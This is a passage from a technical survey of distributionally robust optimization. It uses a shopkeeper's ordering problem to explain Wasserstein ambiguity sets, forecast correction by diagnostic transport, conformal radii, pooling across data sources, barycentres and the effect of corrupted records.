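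The guarantee requires $f$ to belong to the class of functions that the regression can fit. The errors must be independent and light-tailed, with the same distribution in every context. The last condition is the most doubtful for the shopkeeper, since rain may make demand less predictable as well as lower.

*Data-Driven Contextual Optimization with Gaussian Mixtures* (2025) offers a centre that does not need this last condition. It reweights the recorded outcomes according to how probable the new context is given each of them. If a fitted model gives an 80% chance of rain on days with a demand of 70 and a 20% chance on days with a demand of 110, the record of 70 counts four times as much as the record of 110 in the centre for a wet day. The spread can then differ between wet and dry days, though the centre contains only demands that she has already recorded.

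### The floor under refitting

Now let the errors have a standard deviation of 10 on dry days and 20 on wet days. The residual-based centre pools them, so its errors follow an even mixture of the two distributions. The Wasserstein distance from this mixture to the true distribution is 4.0 on both dry and wet days. Ten thousand more days of data would make the estimate of the mixture more accurate but would not reduce this distance.

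Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu give the general argument in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Let $\tilde P_n$ be the forecast after refitting on $n$ observations, and suppose that it converges to some distribution $P^\dagger$. If the model family cannot express the target $P_s$, the distance $\Delta=W_1(P^\dagger,P_s)$ is positive. The triangle inequality gives

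$$W_1(\tilde P_n,P_s)\;\ge\;\Delta-W_1(\tilde P_n,P^\dagger).$$

A ball around $\tilde P_n$ contains the target only if its radius is at least the left-hand side. The last term vanishes as data accumulate, so the radius of a valid ball cannot fall below $\Delta$ in the limit. The bound $L(r+d)$ on conservatism, from the certificate inequality, then cannot fall below $2L\Delta$.

The table shows the result of each course on wet days with unlimited data. The bought model assumes normal errors with a standard deviation of 10 in all weather. Each ball is type 1, its radius equals the remaining distance, and demand is unbounded.

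| Centre for a wet day | Remaining distance | Order | Certified value | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model kept | 8.0 | 96.7 | 36.6 | 27.0 |
| Refitted, with pooled errors | 4.0 | 99.2 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| Output fully corrected | 0 | 103.5 | 25.4 | 25.4 |

The floor adds about 6 to the certified value but only 0.6 to the true cost. Zhou and colleagues note that a positive floor does not imply positive regret for every loss.

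Refitting does not always produce a floor. Kannan and colleagues mention an extension in which the size of the errors varies with the context, and a shopkeeper who refitted that model would have no floor here. The argument is strongest when she does not know what is wrong with her model or is not allowed to change it.

### From levels to a corrected centre

DT-DRO, Zhou and colleagues' method, does not change the forecasting model but learns its errors from outcomes not used to fit it. Let $F(z\,|\,s)$ be the forecast probability that demand is at most $z$ in context $s$.

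The shopkeeper first converts each held-out demand $z_i$ into its level, $u_i=F(z_i\,|\,s_i)$. On a wet day, her model forecasts a normal distribution with mean 90 and standard deviation 10. A demand of 110 lies two standard deviations above the mean, so its level is 0.977.

She then estimates how the levels are distributed in each context:

$$G_s(u)=\Pr(U\le u\,|\,s).$$

If the forecast were right, the levels would be uniform, and 10% of them would exceed 0.9. On wet days about 26% exceed 0.9 and another 26% fall below 0.1, because the true spread is twice the forecast spread. With only two kinds of weather, she can estimate these fractions by counting. For a continuous context such as temperature, Zhou and colleagues use a regression that predicts whether the level falls below each threshold $u$, and they constrain the prediction to rise with $u$.

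The true probability of a demand of at most $z$ is $G_s(F(z\,|\,s))$. Reversing this relation gives the map that corrects the forecast:

$$T_s(z)=F^{-1}\big(G_s^{-1}(F(z\,|\,s))\,\big|\,s\big).$$

On a wet day, a forecast demand of 100 has level 0.841. On held-out wet days, 84.1% of levels lie below 0.977, so the corrected level is 0.977. The forecast reaches that level at a demand of 110, so $T_s(100)=110$. The same steps for other demands give $T_s(z)=90+2(z-90)$. This map doubles every deviation from 90 and turns the forecast into the true distribution, with the smallest mean squared movement of any map that does so. If the model had the right spread but a mean 6 units too low, the map would be $T_s(z)=z+6$.

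### How the map changes the distance

Once DT-DRO has applied the map to every distribution in the original ball, moving mass from $z$ to $z'$ costs

$$\big|T_s^{-1}(z)-T_s^{-1}(z')\big|.$$

On a wet day, the new distance between demands of 110 and 114 is 2 instead of 4, because these outcomes were 100 and 102 before the map stretched them. A transported ball of radius 1 is therefore an ordinary ball of radius 2. With unlimited demand, it adds 6 to the certified value, whereas an ordinary ball of radius 1 would add 3. The new centre is a clear improvement for the shopkeeper, but the new distance makes her guarantee looser at any given radius.

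In a contrasting example from Zhou and colleagues, a planner buys capacity between 0 and 1 at a price of 1 per unit and pays 20 per unit of shortage. She forecasts with certainty that demand will be 0.5. The map sends 0 to 0, 0.5 to 0.8, 0.75 to 0.95 and 1 to 1, and is linear between these points. The corrected centre therefore puts all its probability on a demand of 0.8. The radius is 0.015.

In an ordinary ball, the distance from 0.8 to 1 is 0.2, so the adversary can move $0.015/0.2=7.5\%$ of the probability from 0.8 to 1. The planner's best response is to buy the full capacity of 1, at a certified cost of 1. Under the new distance, the two outcomes are 0.5 apart, because they were 0.5 and 1 before the map. The adversary can now move only 3% of the probability to 1, and the planner buys 0.9 at a certified cost of 0.96.

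The gain arises because the map compresses the outcomes above 0.8, where shortages occur. Zhou and colleagues show that an increasing map of a bounded interval onto itself must stretch some part of the interval, unless it leaves every outcome unchanged. The new distance helps this planner because the stretching happens at low demand, where she has no shortage.

### The radius and the data behind it

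When all outcomes lie in an interval of length $R$, the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the area between their cumulative curves. It is therefore at most $R$ times the largest vertical gap. For containment with probability at least $1-\beta$, this leads to the radius

$$r=R\left[g_n(s,\beta/2)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\beta)}{2M}}\,\right].$$

Here $g_n(s,\beta/2)$ bounds the largest error in the estimated $G_s$ with probability at least $1-\beta/2$, and $M$ is the number of random draws used in place of the forecast distribution.

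The theorem covers a single numerical outcome with a bounded range. The cumulative curves must be continuous and strictly increasing. The held-out observations must be independent draws from the target population, and the forecaster must not have used them to fit the model.

If demand is limited to between 0 and 200, which hardly affects any of the shopkeeper's distributions, 1,000 random draws alone would add 9.4 to the radius at 95% confidence. Zhou and colleagues also allow evenly spaced quantiles of the forecast in place of random draws, which reduces that addition to 0.1. The main obstacle is estimating $G_s$. If the shopkeeper counts levels on 100 held-out wet days, the radius is still about 28. She would need about 4,900 such days to bring it below 4.0, the floor for the refitted centre.

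This radius is pessimistic because it is calculated as if the largest gap between the curves extended over the whole range of demand. If the true spread were 10 and only the mean were wrong, a radius of 2.0 would be enough after refitting the mean on 100 days.

For practical use, Zhou and colleagues suggest setting the radius by resampling the held-out observations to see how much the estimated curve varies, then adding an allowance for smoothing. They call this radius a proxy because its coverage isn't guaranteed for an arbitrary estimator.

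### Four simulated settings

Zhou and colleagues compare five methods:

- Fixed W-DRO puts an ordinary Wasserstein ball around the original forecast.
- Retrained W-DRO refits the same model family on all available history and puts an ordinary ball around the result.
- DT-PTO optimizes for the corrected centre alone, with a radius of zero.
- DT-center W-DRO puts an ordinary ball around the corrected centre.
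- DT-DRO uses the corrected centre together with the changed distance.

In the simulations, outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the costs are those of the planner above, so the best decision is the 95th percentile. The forecasting model is a normal distribution with constant spread and a mean that varies linearly with the context. It is trained on 1,000 observations, and then 100 to 6,400 held-out observations arrive. Each setting has 100 replications.

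| Setting | Target at the test context | Can refitting express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | Mean moves from 0.42 to 0.57 | Yes |
| Uneven spread | Standard deviation of 0.145, much lower in distant contexts | No |
| Skewed outcomes | Gumbel distribution with a long upper tail | No |
| Rare high outcomes | 92% around 0.33 and 8% around 0.84 | No |

DT-DRO's regret generally falls as held-out data accumulate. Retraining becomes competitive under the simple shift once the sample is large, but in the other three settings the methods with a corrected centre have consistently lower regret than retraining.

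DT-center W-DRO and DT-DRO use the same corrected centre, but DT-DRO also changes the distance, so comparing them shows what that change adds. The change matters most for rare high outcomes, where DT-DRO does substantially better. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the distance, because each method selects its own radius.

Two features of the design weaken the case against refitting. First, the retrained model keeps its original 1,000 observations, which come from the old population when there is a shift. With 100 new observations, its estimated mean is still too low by about $0.15\times1000/1100\approx0.14$. Even with 6,400, the error is about 0.02. A forecaster who knew of the shift and dropped the old data would have reached an accurate estimate much sooner.

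The other concerns the radius. Every method with a ball chooses the smallest candidate radius whose certified value covers the average loss in at least 90% of 50 validation batches. The batches contain 500 outcomes from exactly the test context, whereas Kannan and colleagues assume that no such sample exists when they design their rules for choosing a radius. A decision-maker with 500 outcomes from the right context could use their empirical distribution as the centre and would have no forecasting model to correct. The comparison does not include this method.

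### Power outages in Indianapolis

The same five methods are also tested on real data from power outages that an electric utility in Indianapolis recorded between 2014 and 2024. Each month, for each substation, a planner procures enough resources to cover outages up to a duration she chooses. She pays 0.10 for each hour procured and 1 for each hour by which an outage exceeds it, so she aims for the 90th percentile of outage duration. The context includes the previous month's weather, tree cover, maintenance spending and the season.

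Zhou and colleagues fit a Gamma distribution to outages from 2014 to 2016 and make decisions for the 92 months from January 2017 to August 2024. To save computing time, they use a weighted sample of 6,624 outages from six representative substations. Regret is the planner's loss minus the loss she would have had knowing each outage's duration in advance.

Fixed W-DRO becomes more conservative over the years. Monthly retraining reduces the problem, but its results still get worse when conditions change. The three methods with a corrected centre have substantially lower and steadier regret for most of the period, including on outages longer than about 6.7 hours. DT-DRO generally does at least as well as the other two. Since DT-PTO has no ball, most of the improvement probably comes from moving the centre.

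The radius rule may also have contributed. The two methods without a corrected centre start from a larger radius because theirs includes the average distance that the map moves the forecast outcomes. A multiplier then adjusts every radius based on the preceding 12 months, with a target of 90% coverage of average losses, which is weaker than containment of the whole distribution.

The containment theorem does not apply to this study. It used the same 530 sampled outages from 2016 to fit the Gamma model and to estimate its errors, so the held-out data are not independent of the forecast. Outages at the same substation are also unlikely to be independent of one another.

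### What happens when the same data do every job

The independence condition matters because a fitted model fits its training data more closely than new data. Suppose the shopkeeper distinguishes many kinds of weather and estimates mean demand in each from two days. Each estimate lies halfway between the demands on those two days. If the true errors have a standard deviation of 10, the standard deviation of the residuals is only 7.1.

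If she computes levels from those same days, they bunch around 0.5. The map then narrows the forecast's spread to 7.1, although the original spread was right. This puts her centre at least 2.3 units from the target, and adding more kinds of weather, with two days each, does not help. A radius based on the same residuals would be too small for the same reason.

Kannan and colleagues warn of this bias when the sample is small relative to the complexity of the regression. Their remedy is to use leave-one-out residuals, which come from predicting each day with a model fitted to all the others. In the two-day example, these residuals have a standard deviation of 14.1, compared with 12.2 for the error on a new day, so the remedy is conservative here.

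The danger grows with the number of learned parts. In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), the scenarios in the centre, their probabilities, the radius and the transport cost can all depend on the context. Good results on the data used to learn all four would be weak evidence of containment on new days.

Guo sets the radius by split-conformal calibration, which requires separate data. The method needs a collection of similar problems, such as many shops, in which the distance $R_t$ from the centre to the target is known or has a known upper bound. A model fitted on other problems predicts each distance as $\hat R_t$. With $T$ calibration problems, the analyst sorts the errors $R_t-\hat R_t$ and takes the $k$th smallest, where $k=\lceil(T+1)(1-\beta)\rceil$. The radius is this error plus the predicted distance for the new problem.

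If the new problem is exchangeable with the calibration problems, meaning that their order carries no information, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the $T+1$ errors. The ball then contains the target with probability at least $1-\beta$. This argument fails if the calibration problems are also used to fit the prediction model, because their errors would tend to be smaller than the new one.

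Holding data back leaves less for fitting, and a finite radius at 95% confidence requires at least 19 calibration problems. For a shopkeeper whose model is correct apart from its mean, fitting on 50 days instead of 100 mainly weakens the guarantee. The radius rises from 2.0 to 2.8 and the certified value from 18.6 to 21.0, while her average true cost rises by only about 0.06.

In Guo's newsvendor experiment, with 25,000 test problems, ambiguity sets with a learned centre and a split-conformal radius contained the target 95.5% of the time, compared with 91.1% for sets with an empirical centre and a bootstrapped radius. But mean regret was 1.22 with the learned centre, compared with 0.68 with the empirical one. The radius could not affect the orders, so the difference in regret came from the centre.

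Another of Guo's experiments compares a context-dependent centre, produced by a neural network, with an empirical centre that ignores context. Both have split-conformal radii with a 95% target. The percentages below are containment rates, computed with a numerical approximation of the distance.

| Test condition | Contextual centre | Empirical centre |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts like those in training | 94.7% | 95.3% |
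| Unusually low contexts | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Unusually high contexts | 76.2% | 95.5% |
| Wrong forecasting model | 19.4% | 68.9% |

The contextual centre also had higher regret on average over the four conditions. This result comes from a single network on simulated data, but it shows that calibrating a forecast on familiar contexts does not ensure that it is reliable in unfamiliar ones. A shopkeeper who had never recorded a storm would have no held-out levels to correct her forecast for one.

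Records that arrive over time cause a similar difficulty because drift makes the newest day differ from the calibration days. On a simulated sequence of 1,500 steps with abrupt and gradual changes, a split-conformal radius calibrated once covered the target 59.3% of the time. A rule that kept adjusting the radius as results came in covered it 94.9% of the time but needed 123 observations to recover from the abrupt change.

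## Centres built from other populations

Correcting a forecast with held-out outcomes requires many outcomes from the target, and a decision-maker may have only a handful. Suppose the shopkeeper opens a second shop and has long records from the old shop but only five days from the new one. The source distribution now describes demand at the old shop, with mean 100, and the target describes demand at the new shop, with mean 106. Both have a standard deviation of 10.

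### Shrinking towards the old shop

The average of the five days, $\bar z$, has a standard error of 4.5 units. The old shop's mean has almost no sampling error, but it is 6 units too low. She can combine the two by putting a weight $\theta$ on the old mean:

$$\hat m_\theta=\theta\cdot100+(1-\theta)\,\bar z,\qquad \text{mean squared error}=\theta^2\cdot 6^2+(1-\theta)^2\cdot\frac{10^2}{5}.$$

The error is smallest at $\theta=20/(20+36)\approx0.36$. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls a noisy estimate towards a stable one. The table compares the three centres, again for normal demand and a type-1 Wasserstein ball. At each radius, the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least 95%, assuming she knows that the shift is 6 units.

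| Centre | Root-mean-square error of its mean | Radius | Certified value | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old shop only | 6.0 | 6.0 | 30.7 | 15.3 |
| Weight of 0.36 on the old shop | 3.6 | 6.9 | 33.4 | 13.6 |
| Five new days only | 4.5 | 8.8 | 39.0 | 13.9 |

The combined centre gives the cheapest orders, but using the old shop alone as the centre gives the best certificate. The radius around the combined centre has to allow for the chance that the five days from the new shop are unrepresentative, while the old shop's error is fixed at 6. With eight or more days from the new shop, giving them some weight would also reduce the radius.

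The weight of 0.36 is right only if the shift is 6. If the shift were 12, the same weight would give an error of 5.2, which is worse than using the five days alone. She also has to know the size of the shift but not its direction, which is odd. If she knew both, she would add 6 to the old mean and need no new data.

Estimating the shift from the same five days does not help. The squared gap between the new average and the old mean is 56 on average, of which 20 is sampling error, so a natural estimate of the best weight is 20 divided by the squared gap, capped at 1. This puts all the weight on the old shop if her five days average 101.5, but only 0.18 if they average 110.5, even though both averages are within about one standard error of the truth. The method's root-mean-square error is about 4.8, so she would do better to ignore the old shop.

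### Learning the weight from many shops

A chain with thousands of shops can estimate the weight much more reliably, because it needs only one figure for all of them. Gupta and Kallus (2019), in *Data-Pooling in Stochastic Optimization*, consider many separate decision problems, each with few records. For problem $k$, with $N$ records, they replace the empirical distribution $\hat P_k$ with

$$\hat P_k(\alpha)=\frac{N}{N+\alpha}\,\hat P_k+\frac{\alpha}{N+\alpha}\,P_0 .$$

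$P_0$ is an anchor distribution, such as the average over all the shops, and $\alpha$ acts like the number of artificial records drawn from it. The decision-maker then optimizes for $\hat P_k(\alpha)$ with a radius of zero, so pooling moves the centre but adds no robustness.

When the loss is the squared error of an estimated mean, the best $\alpha$ is the average variance divided by the average squared distance between the true means and the anchor's mean. If every shop were like the shopkeeper's new one, this would be $100/36\approx2.8$, and with five records the anchor's weight would be $2.8/7.8\approx0.36$, as before. This value depends on unknown means and variances, but Gupta and Kallus prove that, as the number of problems grows, an estimate of it achieves the same benefit, even if each problem has only a few records. The problems need not be related. Charles Stein (1956) proved a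 similar result for the means of three or more normal distributions.

The benefit is an average over all the problems. With $\alpha=2.8$ and five records, the error falls from 4.5 to 2.9 for a shop whose true mean equals the anchor's, but rises to 5.2 for a shop whose true mean is 12 units away. A manager of the whole chain can accept that trade-off, but the owner of the unusual shop has no reason to.

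For other losses, pooling can fail completely. In one of their examples, demand is either 0 or 1, and unsold units and missed sales cost the same. In every shop, demand is more likely to be 1 than 0, so the best order is 1. If the anchor gives 0 a higher probability than 1, adding its artificial records can change a correct order of 1 to 0, but can never change an incorrect order of 0 to 1.

Pooling can also help when the distributions are far apart. Suppose demand is 140 on 30% of days in every shop, and on the other days takes a lower value that varies by shop. The anchor also gives 140 a probability of 0.3, but puts the remaining 0.7 on a demand of 60. With the shopkeeper's costs, the best order is 140 in every shop and under the anchor. A shop that relies on five days of its own data orders 140 only 47% of the time, because it does so only when at least two of those days had demand of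 140. With full pooling, every shop orders 140, even though the anchor describes the other days badly.

Gupta and Kallus therefore choose $\alpha$ by its effect on costs. Their algorithm scores each candidate value by leave-one-out cross-validation and keeps the one with the lowest total cost over all the problems. They prove that, for many classes of problems with finitely many possible outcomes, this finds the best amount of pooling as the number of problems grows. In a simulation of 10,000 newsvendor problems with 20 records each, the algorithm reduced regret by over 80% compared with sample average approximation. It also gave significant benefits on data from a chain of European drug stores when each problem had a small to moderate number of records.

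### Weights for several sources

A decision-maker with one target and several sources could pool all the records, which weights each source in proportion to its sample size. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses a ball around this pooled distribution as one of its benchmarks. If the shopkeeper pools 100 days from the old shop with five from the new one, the old shop gets 95% of the weight, and the mean of the centre is about 100.3. The weights reflect how much data each source has, not how relevant it is. *Multi-Source Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Graph Learning* criticizes them for this reason and determines the weights through the learning problem instead.

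Guo, Jiang and Shen (2025), in *Optimization with Multi-sourced Information and Unknown Reliability*, weight sources by their past accuracy. Each source predicts the next outcome, and the decision-maker subtracts each of the source's past errors from that prediction, as in a residual-based centre. In their example, the true demands were 10 and 13. The first source predicted 11 and 14, so its errors were 1 and 1. The second predicted 8 and 14, so its errors were −2 and 1. The first source now predicts 6, which is corrected to 5 and 5, and the second predicts 9, which is corrected to 11 and 8. If the decision-maker gives the sources trust weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the centre puts probability 0.6 on a demand of 5 and 0.2 on each of 8 and 11. The ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball around this centre.

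Subtracting past errors removes any constant bias, so a source that is always 6 units too low can be as useful as an unbiased one. After each outcome, the method updates each source's trust weight based on how well that source has predicted. Guo and colleagues report that in experiments on resource allocation and portfolios, reliable sources gained influence and the resulting decisions outperformed those of existing methods on new data.

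The correction assumes that each source's accuracy stays the same over time. The method does not require the sources to be close to the target, so it is widely applicable, but for the same reason the decision-maker cannot tell from the trust weights how large the radius must be for containment.

### Mixtures and barycentres

All the centres so far are mixtures, which average the probabilities that the sources give to each outcome. A Wasserstein barycentre averages the positions of the outcomes instead. For sources $P_1,\dots,P_K$ with weights $\lambda_k$ that add up to 1, the type-2 barycentre is

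$$\bar P=\arg\min_{P}\;\sum_{k=1}^K\lambda_k\,W_2(P,P_k)^2 .$$

Suppose demand is always 0 in one shop and always 10 in another. With equal weights, the mixture gives each of these demands a probability of 0.5, while the barycentre puts all its probability on 5. With the shopkeeper's costs, the best order is 10 under the mixture and 5 under the barycentre.

The better centre depends on how the target relates to the sources. The mixture describes the new shop better if some of its days are like those in the first shop and others are like those in the second, while the barycentre describes it better if the new shop is halfway between the two in size.

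In a less extreme example, mean demand is 100 in one old shop and 112 in another, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. Their barycentre is a normal distribution with mean 106 and standard deviation 10, which is exactly the shopkeeper's target. The mixture has the same mean but a standard deviation of 11.7, and its distance from the target is 1.4. Using the mixture as the centre gives an order of 114.0 instead of 112.7 and, at the smallest valid radius, a certified cost of 19.1 instead of 12.7. The true costs are almost equal, at 12.8 for the mixture and 12.7 for the barycentre. If the new shop instead had some days like those in each old shop, the mixture would be exact, and the barycentre with a radius of zero would certify a cost of 12.7 when the true cost was 15.0.

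Lau and Liu (2022), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Wasserstein Barycenters*, use the barycentre of the sources' empirical distributions as the centre of a Wasserstein ball. One of their results connects the radius with the distances between the target and the sources. For the type-1 distance, suppose that the weighted average distance from the target to the sources is at most $r$. The barycentre minimizes this average, so its own average distance is also at most $r$. By the triangle inequality, the target then lies within $2r$ of the barycentre. A decision-maker who has limits on the distances can therefore find a valid radius. (Type-1 barycentres have a drawback of their own: with two sources, unequal weights put the barycentre on the heavier source, as *Harnessing Heterogeneous Data for Conditional Optimization via Optimal Transport* (2026) points out.)

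With $n$ records from each source, their statistical guarantee gives a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ for a ball that contains the barycentre of the true source distributions with high probability. The guarantee does not cover a separate target distribution, which can lie anywhere, and more source records do not bring the centre any closer to it.

The rate also cannot hold in general. With a single source, the barycentre is that source's empirical distribution, which approaches the true distribution much more slowly in high dimensions. The rate is plausible for fitted normal distributions, which Lau and Liu use in their application. They estimate an inverse covariance matrix, which describes how variables depend on one another, from several sources, and report that the barycentric method outperformed other widely used estimators with both few and many variables.

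### Letting new outcomes choose among centres

The shopkeeper can avoid committing to one weight by preparing several centres and using new sales to choose between them. Taskesen, Yue and colleagues do this for linear regression in *Sequential Domain Adaptation by Synthesizing Distributionally Robust Experts* (2021). They start with many source records, as many target records as there are features, and a stream of new target outcomes. They build ten predictors, called experts, from these data in one of two ways.

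"Interpolate, then Robustify" gives each expert its own weight between source and target. It uses that weight to interpolate between the means and covariance matrices of the two data sets, places a ball around the result and finds the regression with the lowest worst-case squared error over the ball. "Surround, then Intersect" places one ball around the source's moments and another around the target's, and each expert is robust to the distributions that lie in both. An expert with a small source ball stays close to the source, and enlarging the ball lets it move towards the target.

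An online algorithm then predicts with a weighted average of the ten experts, which stay fixed. After each outcome, it increases the weights of experts that did better than the group and exponentially reduces the weights of the others.

Taskesen and colleagues test this on five data sets:

- fares for rides in Boston, with Uber as the source and Lyft as the target
- birth weights in the United States in 2018, from boys to girls
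- life expectancy, from developing to developed countries
- house prices in King County, from houses built between 1950 and 2000 to newer ones
- house prices in California, from houses near the ocean to houses inland

The table shows cumulative squared error after 100 target outcomes, averaged over 100 runs and divided by the best method's error on the same data set. The two robust methods use a Wasserstein-type distance between moments.

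| Data set | Interpolated, with a ball | Intersected balls | Interpolated, no ball | Reweighted source records | Target regression, refitted | Pooled regression, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride fares | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.41 | 1.12 | 31.25 | 1.57 |
| Birth weights | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.75 | 104.75 | 3.19 |
| Life expectancy | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.08 | 20.42 | 2.10 |
| King County | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.27 | 1.18 | 2.72 | 1.12 |
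| California | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.14 | 5.81 | 3.39 |

The third column shows the best of five non-robust interpolations, whose experts lie mostly near the source. The two regressions on the right do worse than the robust methods at this stage, even though they are refitted after every outcome. Versions of the robust methods based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence were much less reliable, with errors up to 199 times the best after five outcomes. They require inverting the target's covariance matrix, which is nearly singular when estimated from so few records.

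It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from moving the centre. For the interpolated experts, the ball is equivalent to a penalty on large regression coefficients. The competitors have a penalty of only one millionth, which is practically none, although a regression with as many coefficients as records badly needs one. The non-robust method also differs in averaging fitted coefficients instead of moments. A competitor with the same interpolated moments and a well-chosen ordinary penalty would have made a fairer comparison.

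The shopkeeper could use the same idea with ten centres whose means run from 100 to the average of her five days. Each morning she would order a weighted average of their ten orders, gradually giving more weight to the centres with low costs. She would not need to know the shift, but she would have no certified value, because her order would no longer come from a single ambiguity set.

### When the target has no recorded outcomes

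Before the new shop opens, the shopkeeper has no sales there to guide the weights, but she may know something about the local conditions. Suppose it rains on 20% of days at the new location and 50% at the old one, and mean demand at the old shop is again 106 on dry days and 90 on wet ones. Weighting the old shop's demand distribution for each kind of weather by how often that weather occurs at the new location gives a centre with a mean of 102.8, compared with the old shop's overall mean of 98.

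*Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) borrows the source's conditional distribution in this way and uses it as the centre of a set. The method assumes that the true target lies both in this set and near the source, but customers at the two locations may still react differently to rain.

In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), the learner has labelled data from several sources but only unlabelled data from the target. The method also works with a single source, by drawing many random subsamples and treating each as a separate source. Some subsamples may happen to resemble one group in the population. Subsampling protects against a target that consists of the same groups in different proportions, but not against one that contains a new group.

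Without outcomes or context from the target, the decision-maker has to choose the weights by judgement. *Harnessing Heterogeneous Data for Conditional Optimization via Optimal Transport* offers one way to keep that judgement consistent. If the decision-maker has already specified a limit on how far each source may be from the target, sources with smaller limits get larger weights.

A source may describe a different kind of outcome from the target. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (Chen, Shi and Soh, 2026) gives the example of a policymaker who needs to know how people meet during a pandemic but has data only on a social network. The paper uses the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances between pairs of outcomes in one space with those in the other. One can then centre an ordinary Wasserstein ball on the distribution over the target's outcomes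 that best matches the source.

They construct an example in which this fails. The centre, estimated from 40 source observations, is slightly closer to a misleading distribution that omits some possible outcomes (squared distance 0.0333) than to the true target (0.0340), so any ball around it that contains the target also contains the misleading distribution. A Gromov-Wasserstein ball around the original source data can separate the two, because the squared distance from the source data is at most 0.024 for the target and at least 0.035 for the misleading distribution.

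That distance would be useless to the shopkeeper. Moving every demand up by 6 units leaves the gaps between demands unchanged, so the Gromov-Wasserstein distance between her two shops is zero. The distance would still be zero if the shift raised mean demand to 10,000. If demand has no upper limit, even a ball of radius zero would give her no finite bound on her costs.

### Source knowledge in the transport cost

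Source data can also influence the ambiguity set without moving its centre. *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) keeps the centre on the target data and uses a predictor fitted to the source to change the transport cost. In linear regression, let $\theta$ now be the source's coefficient vector. If the adversary moves an observation's features by $\Delta$, the source model's prediction changes by $\theta^\top\Delta$, and the method adds to the transport cost whenever this change is nonzero. A parameter $\lambda$ sets the size of the addition and represents confidence in the source. When $\lambda$ is infinite, the adversary can make only movements with $\theta^\top\Delta=0$.

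Suppose the source's coefficients are 2 and 1. With infinite $\lambda$, the adversary can move the two features only in proportion to 1 and −2. It then cannot change the prediction of a target model with coefficients of 4 and 2, because $4\times1-2\times2=0$, but moving the features by 1 and −2 changes the prediction of a model with coefficients of 1 and 1 by −1. Optimising for the worst case therefore favours coefficients in the same proportions as the source's, whatever their overall size.

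Changing the transport cost suits a source that gives the relative importance of the features correctly but exaggerates or understates all their effects. An interpolated centre would carry part of that error into the target model. If the source gets the relative importance wrong, the changed cost also does harm, but this fades as target data accumulate and the decision-maker reduces the radius, because the centre contains no source records.

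### What pooling cannot learn

Every method for weighting sources, except those that use new outcomes as they arrive, needs some information about how the sources relate to the target. In *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020), Hanneke and Kpotufe ask whether an algorithm could learn this from the data. They study classification, in which a learner uses data sets from many populations to assign labels to objects. The setting looks favourable because the same classifier is best for every population.

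If the learner knew how informative each population was about the target, its error could fall as the number of populations grew, even with a fixed number of records from each. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that no algorithm can guarantee this improvement without that knowledge. A few records per population are not enough to distinguish informative populations from uninformative ones, and increasing the number of populations adds more of both kinds.

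The theorem is consistent with the success of data pooling across thousands of shops. It concerns performance on a single target and compares the learner with one who could choose the best combination of data sets. Gupta and Kallus instead reduce the average cost over all problems, and they choose only one number, the amount of shrinkage towards a given anchor.

The theorem is about classification error and does not directly cover ambiguity sets. A shopkeeper who has a reliable upper limit on the shift can still choose a radius that guarantees containment. But learning the weights presents a similar obstacle, as the five-day example showed. Keehan and colleagues observe that DRO methods for several sources typically assume many samples from each, which makes the obstacle less serious.

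Hanneke and Kpotufe also show that if the learner can rank the populations by their distance from the target, without knowing the distances, a simple procedure based on the ranking comes close to the best possible combination. A shopkeeper, for example, might be able to rank shops this way from their location and clientele before she could estimate how many units of demand separate them. The best combination may leave out some populations entirely, even though they all share the same best classifier.

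## Corrupted data and the position of the centre

An adaptive centre follows new records whether or not they are correct. A cashier may mistype a sale, a till may count one twice, or someone may alter the books deliberately. To isolate the effect of such errors, suppose that demand has not shifted and the shopkeeper has enough records to make sampling error negligible, but a random 2% of them are 300 units too high.

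### One distance, two kinds of damage

The false records shift the empirical centre by a Wasserstein-1 distance of $0.02\times300=6$, the same distance as the real shift in mean demand from 100 to 106. Once the real shift is in the records, it raises the order by 6 units and leaves the lowest expected loss under the centre at 12.7. The false records raise the order only from 106.7 to 107.2, but they raise that expected loss from 12.7 to 30.0. This increase of 17.3 is close to the certificate inequality's limit of $3\times6=18$, and the certified value rises by the same amount at any radius.

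The order hardly changes because it is a percentile. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the records is far too high, the shopkeeper orders the $0.75/(1-\varepsilon)$ quantile of the correct ones, which here is the 76.5th percentile. The order is the same whether the false records show 400 or 4,000. Her true expected cost rises by about 0.02 a day.

Her decision would not be protected in this way if a missed sale cost her 99 instead of 3. She would then order the 99th percentile, and the same false records would raise her order from 123 to 400. The type of centre matters too, as the table shows for her usual costs and a radius of zero.

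| Centre | Order | Certified value | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct records | 106.7 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Records with 2% false | 107.2 | 30.0 | 12.7 |
| Normal, mean fitted, standard deviation known | 112.7 | 12.7 | 14.7 |
| Normal, mean and standard deviation fitted | 135.1 | 54.9 | 35.1 |
| Normal, median fitted, standard deviation known | 107.0 | 12.7 | 12.7 |

The third row is the most misleading result because a normal centre with a fitted mean changes in response to the false records exactly as it would to a real shift of 6, and its certified value does not indicate the error. Fitting the median instead of the mean removes almost all of the error.

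False records can also make a certificate too low. If the busiest 2% of days are recorded as ordinary days with demand of 106, the certified value at radius zero falls to about 11.7, below the true cost of 12.7. No record looks unusual, but the empirical centre moves by only about 0.4, so a small radius restores the guarantee.

### Letting the centre vary

Blanchet and colleagues contrast DRO, where the adversary acts after the decision, with robust statistics, where the adversary has already corrupted the data but the records still contain information about the correct distribution. The statistician can therefore try to correct for the corruption.

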